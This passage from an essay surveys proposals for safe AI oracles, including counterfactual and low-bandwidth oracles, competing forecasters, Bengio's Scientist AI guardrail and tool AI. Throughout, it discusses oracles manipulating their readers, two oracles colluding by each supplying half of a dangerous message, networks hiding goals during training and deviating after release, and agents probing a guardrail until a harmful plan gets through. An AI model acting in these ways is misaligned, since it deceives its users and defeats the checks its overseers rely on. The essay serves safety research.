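In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong situation. It assumes that nobody will read it, but people who ask an oracle a question know that they will read the answer. An investor who wants to know what the company will earn needs 7.8, not 6. Someone who knew the 70 and 60 per cent figures could work out the correction, but nobody knows such figures for real companies.

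For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer may be the right one. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false, because they intend to prevent the harm. A health minister deciding whether to act on an epidemic would want to know how many people will fall ill if the government does nothing. A counterfactual oracle comes close to answering this, but its forecast excludes only the effect of its own answer. If hospital reports would have prompted the government to act anyway, the forecast includes that response.

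Learning is also slow because only erasures produce feedback. If 1 question in 100 leads to an erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Raising the rate to 1 in 10 cuts this to 10,000 questions, but people then lose a tenth of the answers, possibly including urgent ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once and adding up the scores, so that each erasure gives more feedback.

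Operators who lose an answer may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question, which breaks the design. If the first oracle can anticipate this, its best forecast describes a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. Suppose the second oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company above. People read this and the profit becomes 7.8, so the first oracle does best by forecasting 7.8. In the usual case, when no erasure occurs, people read 7.8 instead of 6, and the profit rises to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The operators wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast for a world where nobody reads either answer, but the first oracle gives them E(F | E₁).

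If the second oracle manipulated its readers, the first would treat the results as part of the world it had to predict, so the damage could go beyond a wrong number. Operators therefore have to do without an answer when the screen is blank.

### Incentives as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse the counterfactual oracle with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. They prove that, once any information that is no use to the decision is removed, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, an arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, so the oracle is able to influence the world. It also has an incentive to do so, because the reward depends on whether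 the answer was right, and a second arrow therefore leads from the state of the world to the reward.

A counterfactual oracle cannot increase its reward by using its answer to change the world. If people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, whatever happens in the world. The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and an unread answer cannot affect the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not, and connects only the second to the reward.

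If such a diagram is right, the lack of a chain of arrows rules out an incentive, while a chain shows only that an incentive is possible, depending on the numbers. But a designer could easily leave out an arrow from today's answer to tomorrow's reward, or from the answer to the scoring machine. The diagrams also treat the system as if it pursued its reward. After training, a system may receive no reward, and Everitt and colleagues call its utility "a kind of fiction" that is still useful for predicting behaviour. If training left the system with some other goal, the diagram would describe the wrong incentives.

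Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle never erases an answer. The system learns about the actual world, where people read its answers, and then builds a modified model in which they always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts the future in the modified model and shows that answer to users. The system must therefore predict a situation that never occurs in its records. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. The approach also requires a system whose model of the world has an identifiable part for the screen, so that designers can change it, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's version needs only a way to hide the answer.

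### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The oracle must choose from a list of answers that the operators are confident are harmless. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message that the operators consider too short to be dangerous. In the pessimistic model, the output that leads to release still exists, but the oracle cannot select it.

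The reward can depend on anything people observe afterwards. If the oracle is asked which company on a list of n will have the best-performing shares next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's final rank. With five companies, naming the best gives a reward of 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The reward can also be a personal judgement. To find out which research project is most promising, a funder could support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A counterfactual oracle could not answer this question so easily, because its reward has to come from an automatic system.

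The reward must be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current question, so that the oracle gains nothing from effects that would come only after later answers. Otherwise the oracle could benefit from a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages, so limiting each answer does not limit the conversation as a whole.

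For further protection, the operators reset the system to the same saved state after each question, so that it cannot remember its earlier answers. Episodic reward already removes the motive for spreading a message over many answers, and resetting makes this harder to do. However, the readers still remember every answer and can combine them. Boxed Myopic AI, a related design, combines episodic reward with physical confinement.

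Using several oracles can bring back the incentive to manipulate. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but they would have checked only the 32 possible messages for each half, not the 1,024 combinations. If neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered, each could gain by supplying half of a dangerous message.

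Splitting the message between two oracles is safe if the operators can verify the first half by itself. They then reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second, so the first has nothing to gain from the combined message. For example, the first oracle could say which half of a building contains a gas leak, and engineers could check before asking the second about individual rooms. Operators usually can't check half of a password by itself.

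A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answers from a short list, which prevents elaborate messages, but it can still make an answer come true because people always read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Suppose an oracle is asked which company's shares will rise most next week, and without a forecast company A's would rise by 8 per cent and company B's by 6 per cent. If being named adds 1 percentage point to either, A remains the best answer and the question is suitable. But if B is small and being named would add 5 points, naming B makes its shares rise by 11 per cent and beat A's. Either answer would be correct once given, so the oracle's choice would decide which shares rose most.

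### Forecasting each possible response

Another approach is to ask the oracle what will happen after each response its readers might make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision.

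The forecaster may still gain by steering the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, action A succeeds half the time, action B succeeds a quarter of the time, and the reader takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the reader chooses A and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster gives A only a 20 per cent chance, the reader chooses B, where an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.19. The false forecast about A is never penalised, because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules cannot ensure correct forecasts in general, even when the forecasts are conditional on the reader's action.

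One proposed remedy rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the reader, plus an accuracy bonus too small to change which action is best. This requires a numerical measure of what the reader wants, a measure that oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. A second remedy estimates how much of the penalty comes from unavoidable uncertainty and subtracts it. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero for either action, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the reader to B. But this method needs at least two observed outcomes for each action that people take, and many important decisions happen only once.

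Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. Suppose the reader goes by the more favourable forecast for each action. If two forecasters both give A a 20 per cent chance, the reader chooses B and the forecasters tie. If one switches to the honest 50 per cent, the reader chooses A. The honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the reader can identify the best action and has an accurate forecast for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves that.

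Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training the models in a way that let them gain by influencing the choice. Without competition, the models' accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that every forecaster has the true probabilities and optimizes only its own score, so they would not cover two systems that shared another goal and both benefited from the same false forecast.

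Heitzig's oracle still predicts what will happen in the actual world, where people have read its answer, but it can't choose between self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each come true if announced. The oracle reports the smallest set of probabilities that matches the results of announcing each of its subsets, including the empty one, which means giving no answer. Under certain conditions, and if the answer has to be an interval, it runs from the probability when the oracle stays silent to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the startup has a 40 per cent chance when the oracle is silent, repeated forecasting leads to 10 per cent, so the answer is "10 to 40 per cent".

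A fixed rule determines this answer, so the oracle has nothing to decide. But the founder never learns that 90 per cent was possible. A variant that includes every fixed point gives "10 to 90 per cent", which is little help. The calculation also requires estimating how people would react to many answers the oracle never gives. Heitzig offers the method as a complement to Scientist AI, a programme for building predictors without goals.

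### Questions that fit each design

Any of these oracles is suited to a question about a comet's position, because the forecast can't affect the comet's path and astronomers can check the answer. The designs differ on questions where people's reactions to the answer can affect the outcome.

| Design | Suitable question | Unsuitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | How many flu cases will there be next month if nobody sees this forecast? | What will the company earn after investors read this forecast? |
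| Low-bandwidth oracle | Which of these 30 sites has the most groundwater? | Which of these 30 small companies will attract the most investment after the oracle names one? |
| Competing forecasters | What would happen under each of these ten policies? | What would be a better policy than these ten? |

The list of actions for competing forecasters also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but does not specify the dish. A forecaster could still influence what the professor orders by predicting that the professor will not enjoy the meal. A longer list fixes this with little extra work, because the reader can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining actions with the other, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 actions.

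None of the designs handles a request for a new medical treatment well. To reward a counterfactual oracle, someone would have to make and test the treatment during an erasure. The answer would then affect the world in the case where the oracle earns its reward, which restores the incentive the design was meant to remove. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose from a list of treatments, and competing forecasters can predict how each would perform in a trial, but researchers have to think of the treatments first in both cases.

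## Training a predictor that has no goals

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs start with an oracle that may already have goals, and set its rewards so that it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train an oracle so that it never acquires goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. They hoped the system would help scientists, check the actions of AI agents and make research on even smarter systems safer.

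Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the mathematics. The central component is now a "Predictor", which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output might be 0.05.

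In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and ways to act. They want to maximise intelligence while limiting the other two. By their definition, a system has a goal if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. For example, a program that learns only to match a set of labelled X-rays favours neither "healthy" nor "ill", but it would favour "ill" if its designers counted every example of "ill" twice.

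Bengio and colleagues think current training methods produce unintended goals in two ways. Language models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which encourages flattery. Scientist AI would change both the data and the training signal.

### Recording who said what

A language model becomes more likely to write "the Earth is flat" if the sentence appears often enough in its training data. The data for Scientist AI would instead record that a particular source made this claim at a particular time, which is true even though the claim is false. This process, called contextualization, sorts records into two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*,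 give the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

The predictor should use Bayes' rule, which adjusts the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is closed today. A newspaper reports a closure on 90 per cent of the days when the bridge is closed and 1 per cent of the days when it is open. If the newspaper reports a closure today, the probability rises to (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 91 per cent. If the report instead comes from a prankster who announces a closure every day, the probability stays at 10 per cent however often the prankster repeats the claim, whereas a model that imitated its sources would repeat the claim too.

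The full calculation starts from a prior, which gives each candidate causal model of the world an initial probability. As in AIXI, shorter descriptions get more weight. Updating the prior on the whole dataset gives the posterior, which is the Predictor's training target. The training loss is zero if all the Predictor's answers match the posterior and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on what those answers might cause. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. Nobody can calculate it exactly in practice, so a neural network has to approximate it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would bring the network closer to this target and so make it safer and more accurate.

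Another component, the Explainer, generates statements that could explain the evidence, such as "the bridge is closed" or "the newspaper copied the prankster". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can average over several sets of them to improve its answer. Whenever the data includes somebody's claim that X, the Explainer must include the statement "X is true". This trains the Predictor to judge claims on subjects where it has no direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations, because one fact can explain what many unconnected people say.

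This is plausible for the melting point of iron, which affects furnaces, textbooks and laboratory records everywhere, but less so for a subject in which most writers have copied the same mistake and few people have measured anything. The proposal also lists what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. A person or program would have to sort an enormous amount of text, and any false measurement labelled as an observation would enter the data as a fact.

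### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never selects a model by the effects its outputs have after release. This applies to the reward, each update to the network and the choice between saved versions. If a developer releases two versions of a forecaster for a month and keeps the one with the better record, that version may have done better because investors believed its forecasts and made them come true. Under consequence-invariant training, the developer can't compare the versions this way but may compare them on the fixed training data.

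The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it if such a forecast differs from the posterior, but never because an answer led to a bad result.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property formally, using symmetries between possible futures. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true, so the Predictor could be accurate and still steer the counter. But the prior treats left and right alike, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts a 70 per cent chance of moving right from +3, it must forecast a 70 per cent chance of moving left from −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter towards +5 from everywhere, because that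 would require making a step right more likely than a step left from both places.

Steering towards 0 is still possible, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. In realistic cases the symmetries are much more complicated. The property is also hard to test for by observing a system's behaviour, so outsiders would probably have to inspect the training process.

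The rule covers one training run at a time. Developers may add the observed effects of the Predictor's answers to the data for a later run as ordinary records. But if they also redesign the system after each run to please its users, they are again selecting it by the consequences of its answers, only more slowly. They would have to avoid this for as long as they kept building new versions.

### Withholding risky answers

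A predictor without goals would help a poisoner as readily as a doctor. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they will. Before releasing this number, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the user receives it and if the user receives nothing. If the first figure is 30 per cent, the software withholds the answer and returns "noprediction".

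Bengio and colleagues compare the odds of harm with and without the answer, where the odds are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent without the answer and 30 per cent with it, the answer multiplies the odds by about 430. Designers might decide to withhold any answer that raises the odds by 10 per cent or more. This rule would be stricter about rare harms than likely ones. An answer that increased the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would double the odds, so the software would withhold it. An answer that increased the probability from 50 to 52 per cent would raise the odds by only 8 per cent, so the software would release it.

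Small increases can accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the odds by 5 per cent, they would multiply the odds by about 130, so designers need a limit for the whole series as well. The method also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice, which may be false if a paramedic is asking about a dose.

The Predictor estimates harm by averaging over theories, so its estimate can be low even when one plausible theory predicts disaster. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 99 per cent and predicts that an action is harmless, while theory B has 1 per cent and predicts certain disaster. The average risk is 1 per cent, but if B is true the risk is 100 per cent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio and others, instead bounds the risk according to the true theory, whichever that is. A simple form of the bound uses the true theory's prior probability,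 w, and the probability of failure that the designers will accept, δ.

1. Each observation raises or lowers the posterior probability of the true theory. If the observations really come from that theory, the inverse of this probability does not increase on average.
2. A positive quantity that does not increase on average has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. In the same way, a gambler playing a fair game with £1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20.
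3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability therefore never falls below δ × w.
4. The true theory is then always among those with a posterior probability of at least δ × w, so the real risk is no higher than the highest risk that any of them predicts.

If w is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the guardrail must consider every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.05 per cent. It would therefore take B's prediction into account and block the action.

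The bound holds only if the true theory is among those considered, so that w is above zero. If every theory misdescribes a new virus, even the most pessimistic may predict much less harm than the virus will do. The 2026 design also requires the set to contain at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that their models can use any statement in natural language, mathematics or code. But in a set that large, the true model would probably have a tiny prior. To be sure of including it, designers would have to set the cutoff so low that far-fetched theories could block useful actions.

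### The 2026 safety bound

Training never quite reaches the posterior, so the safety of the design depends on what kind of imperfect predictor it produces. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering. The harm might be that the system makes itself much harder for people to inspect or shut down. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior, and they define two numbers:

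- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts with a single band, where the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value. That starting value is at most R_shell, so the fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions across the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

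| Band | Dangerous fraction at the start | Largest increase in training | Highest possible fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a billion | 10 times | 10 in a billion |
| Medium loss | 4 in a billion | 50 times | 200 in a billion |
| Low loss | 2 in a billion | 1,000 times | 2,000 in a billion |

R_shell is 4 in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, so the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 4,000 in a billion, or 1 in 250,000. This bound is twice the highest figure in the last column because the theorem combines the worst starting fraction with the worst increase, even when they come from different bands.

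If C_bad were 250 million, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out. The theorem would hold even if training produced a dangerous predictor every time, because C_bad would then have to be at least 250 million. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. One of those conditions is that this product is small.

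Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small by imagining the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns per user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1 predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

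Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the argument for a small R_shell is much weaker without it. Suppose a predictor had wrongly learned that gradual persuasion is never harmful. This one error could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1 predictor in 1,000 in some band had it, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. Whether errors about harm usually have many separate causes or a few shared ones is an empirical question about trained networks.

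The case for a small C_bad is that training has no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if it rewards some feature that is common among them. To check for this, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which ones are dangerous.

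In practice, no one can compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Sampling is especially hard in the low-loss bands, which matter most, because a network with random settings will almost never forecast well.

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions and a finite C_bad | Proved |
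| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Argued to be plausible |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Argued to be plausible |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning in every subject | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

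A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. This does not guarantee that the system is safe after a finite amount of training, which is when people would have to use it.

What counts as dangerous also depends on the posterior. If nothing in the data suggests that a new solvent is toxic, a predictor that recommends it is not dangerous by this definition, even if the solvent kills people. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by ignorance and other honest mistakes, by deliberate misuse, and by interactions between several predictors.

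### Goals that arise during training

Training adjusts a network according to its answers, without determining how it arrives at them. In the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, because such a search happens to give good answers. The goal could differ from the one the developers intended. In the case that worried the researchers most, the network understands that it is in training and gives the desired answers so that training won't change its goal before release. Consequence-invariant training alone doesn't rule this out, because a network could develop such a goal without being rewarded for the consequences of its answers.

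Bengio and colleagues reply that a network whose answers all matched the posterior could not act on a hidden goal. A network whose answers did not all match could cause the harms they consider only through a coordinated set of wrong answers. It would then count as a dangerous predictor, and the bound would cover it regardless of its internal workings. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. It has no incentive to influence future data because the current run uses a fixed dataset.

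One participant in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* added that training should actively remove such goals. If part of a network made a worse prediction now to make later predictions easier, its error would increase, and training would weaken that part with nothing to counteract the change. This is a good argument about goals that reduce accuracy during training, but if a network answered every training question correctly and deviated only after release, training would have no error to correct.

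Bengio and colleagues require training to include the kinds of questions about harm that the guardrail will ask. This helps only if the network cannot tell a training question from a real one. LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as developers often do in training, or added random noise. All the models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such a signal to recognise training. The experiment does not show that any model does so, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that models are unable to tell training from use.

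An accurate predictor might also let hostile people influence its readers, because a good model of the world includes those people. Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. In the discussion of *formal inner alignment prospectus*, a participant imagined a Dr Nefarious who knows that people will ask the predictor what he is going to do. If it predicts him correctly, he controls the answer and can use it to manipulate them. For example, he could commit himself to whatever threat would frighten them most.

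To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting public users ask only for facts, not for predictions of how agents would behave. The restriction would block direct questions of this kind and, if applied strictly, many questions about markets, elections and policies, which depend on what people do.

### Knowledge the system cannot put into words

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to get a system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by cameras. A thief takes the diamond and fools the cameras, but the AI's internal model represents the theft. The AI could have learned to answer "Is the diamond there?" from that model, or to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would give. Both methods produce the same answers in every case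 that people can label correctly, so training on those labels does not determine which one the AI learns.

Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI's language distinguishes the two answers. "The guard said the diamond is there" and "The diamond is there" are different statements, and users ask about the second. The Explainer must express its reasoning as statements, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and the final answer depends on these probabilities. If a plausible explanation did not support its conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent and the training loss would increase.

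Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could represent things it cannot express as statements. They also rely on "The diamond is there" keeping its ordinary meaning, when it could come to mean "A careful observer with good instruments would say the diamond is there". They expect such a hidden meaning to fit the data less compactly, since it has to agree with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions in many subjects. This seems likely for a crude substitute, but the careful-observer meaning is harder to exclude, because people produced most of the data by using instruments and writing down what they believed.

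They argue that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because unreported knowledge is dangerous only if it produces a coordinated set of wrong answers. But a network that reported what an observer would believe could be wrong about every successful deception at once. A shared cause like this would make R_shell larger than the chatbot calculation suggests.

### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

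In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that Scientist AI could predict what would happen in a simulated world where it does not exist or has no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle, it would then give an investor the wrong figure, because the prediction would leave out its own effects.

In the newer design, software sends the Predictor a series of conditional queries. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, these would cover how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and so on. The software would then look for forecasts that match the Predictor's estimates, and would find 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The Predictor estimates the effect of each forecast but does not choose between them. If no forecast matches, as when an epidemic warning prevents the epidemic, the software can publish the one that comes closest.

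Bengio and colleagues would let the software use an auditable rule to choose the matching forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would presumably be 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast. The lowest-harm rule is better for the bank's customers, but it steers events by design. Its advantage over a manipulative oracle is that people know what it steers towards.

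Both versions need accurate answers about forecasts that nobody has published, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The training data cannot show how customers would have reacted to a different forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial situations to the data in which a published prediction affects the outcome. These could teach the Predictor that forecasts have effects, but would teach it little about how a crowd of frightened depositors behaves.

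### Attaching the predictor to an agent

Tallinn objected that anyone could turn Karnofsky's two-line program into an agent by attaching a second program. The same objection applies to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent this, and Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that developers will have to restrict access and governments will have to regulate it.

Bengio himself wants to build agents that use the Predictor. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and separate software allows the installation only if these estimates are within fixed limits. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing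 its safety guarantees. Such an agent would answer the objection that customers want agents, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of these agents to future work.

Even a guardrail that rarely errs can fail, because an agent searches for plans the guardrail will approve. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent submits a million harmful plans while looking for one that achieves its goal, about 100 will pass. These can be scattered, unintentional errors, which the safety bound does not cover. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trusted verifier checking the work of an untrusted prover. But a sound proof checker never accepts a false theorem, however many attempts it receives. With a predictor that estimates probabilities, each attempt gives the agent another chance to find an error.

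### Progress by late 2026

Critics also say that Scientist AI will arrive too late, Wiblin reports, because frontier systems are improving very fast and cost a great deal to match. The objection is more serious because Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. TRT World put LawZero's funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million. Bengio's plan was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

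He has replied that the new architecture need not cost more than current ones, that developers could build it in stages and that it might turn out more capable. Building in stages would help because a guardrail for one narrow task could be useful before anyone had a complete Scientist AI. The claim about cost is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized data keep all the information in the original text, so the same computing power should be enough, but they describe this as an unverified engineering requirement. Their design also starts from a network with random settings, so developers could not save money by adapting an existing language model.

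By late 2026, most of what LawZero had published about Scientist AI was theory. The paper with the safety bound reports no experiments, and the study of disturbed activity used other organisations' language models. LawZero says in *your ai sounds confident doesnt mean its right* that it is developing Scientist AI. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

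Researchers can study some of the open questions before a finished system exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Researchers could also test whether a model distinguishes between X being true and somebody having said X, using pairs of questions that differ only in which of the two they ask about, in subjects where the model has seen few direct measurements. If it failed, there would be little reason to trust the guardrail's estimates of harm, which depend on the same distinction.

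## Tool AI and the pressure to build agents

Bengio plans to build agents on top of a predictor without goals. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that advanced AI could do most of its useful work without agents, because a tool could calculate the best action and leave people to carry it out. Critics have disputed whether anyone can build a very capable tool, whether it would be much safer than an agent, and whether developers would stop at tools if they could also build agents. These questions are separate, since tools could be feasible and safe and developers might still build agents because customers prefer them.

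### Why Karnofsky expected tools

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives two reasons for picturing advanced AI as a tool by default. The first is that ordinary software, such as Google Maps, already works as a tool. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. The second is that Karnofsky saw no reason for software to change form as it kept overtaking people in new domains.

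The other reason is that an intelligent system presumably considers several actions and scores each of them before acting, so programmers should be able to separate the scoring from the acting. Karnofsky was not highly confident about this. He accepted that some designs might not allow it, such as a copied and enhanced human brain whose workings nobody understood. But he thought that with most of these designs, nobody could give the system a safe utility function either.

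He distinguished a tool from the boxed agent that other writers on oracles assumed, and from an agent with a utility function that made it want to answer helpfully. He thought such a function would probably be as hard to write as one for a safe unrestricted agent. A tool, as he described it, has no goals. Google Maps might misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking that route. It calculates scores for the routes and displays them, and neither step involves trying to maximize some quantity in the world.

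A capable tool might also help people design safe agents. They could ask it what an agent with a particular utility function would do, and study the answer before building that agent. Karnofsky thought this could make the existing theoretical work on safe agents unnecessary.

He also answered three objections:

- **Self-improvement.** Some people expected advanced AI to emerge from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
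- **Data collection.** A tool may need more information to score its options, and gathering information is an action. Karnofsky would give the tool a fixed set of data and have it explain what else it needed. People could later stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved harmless.
- **The race for power.** People might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

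Even if the last reply is right, some people might still build agents, and preventing that would be a matter of controlling people rather than designing AI.

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Singularity Institute, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought its argument about tools was wrong, but admitted that the institute had not written a clear answer to it.

### A request to prevent human suffering

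Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* tests the idea on an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases and keeps everybody young. Both score well if the measure is the amount of suffering. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a tool would list both and people would choose the second.

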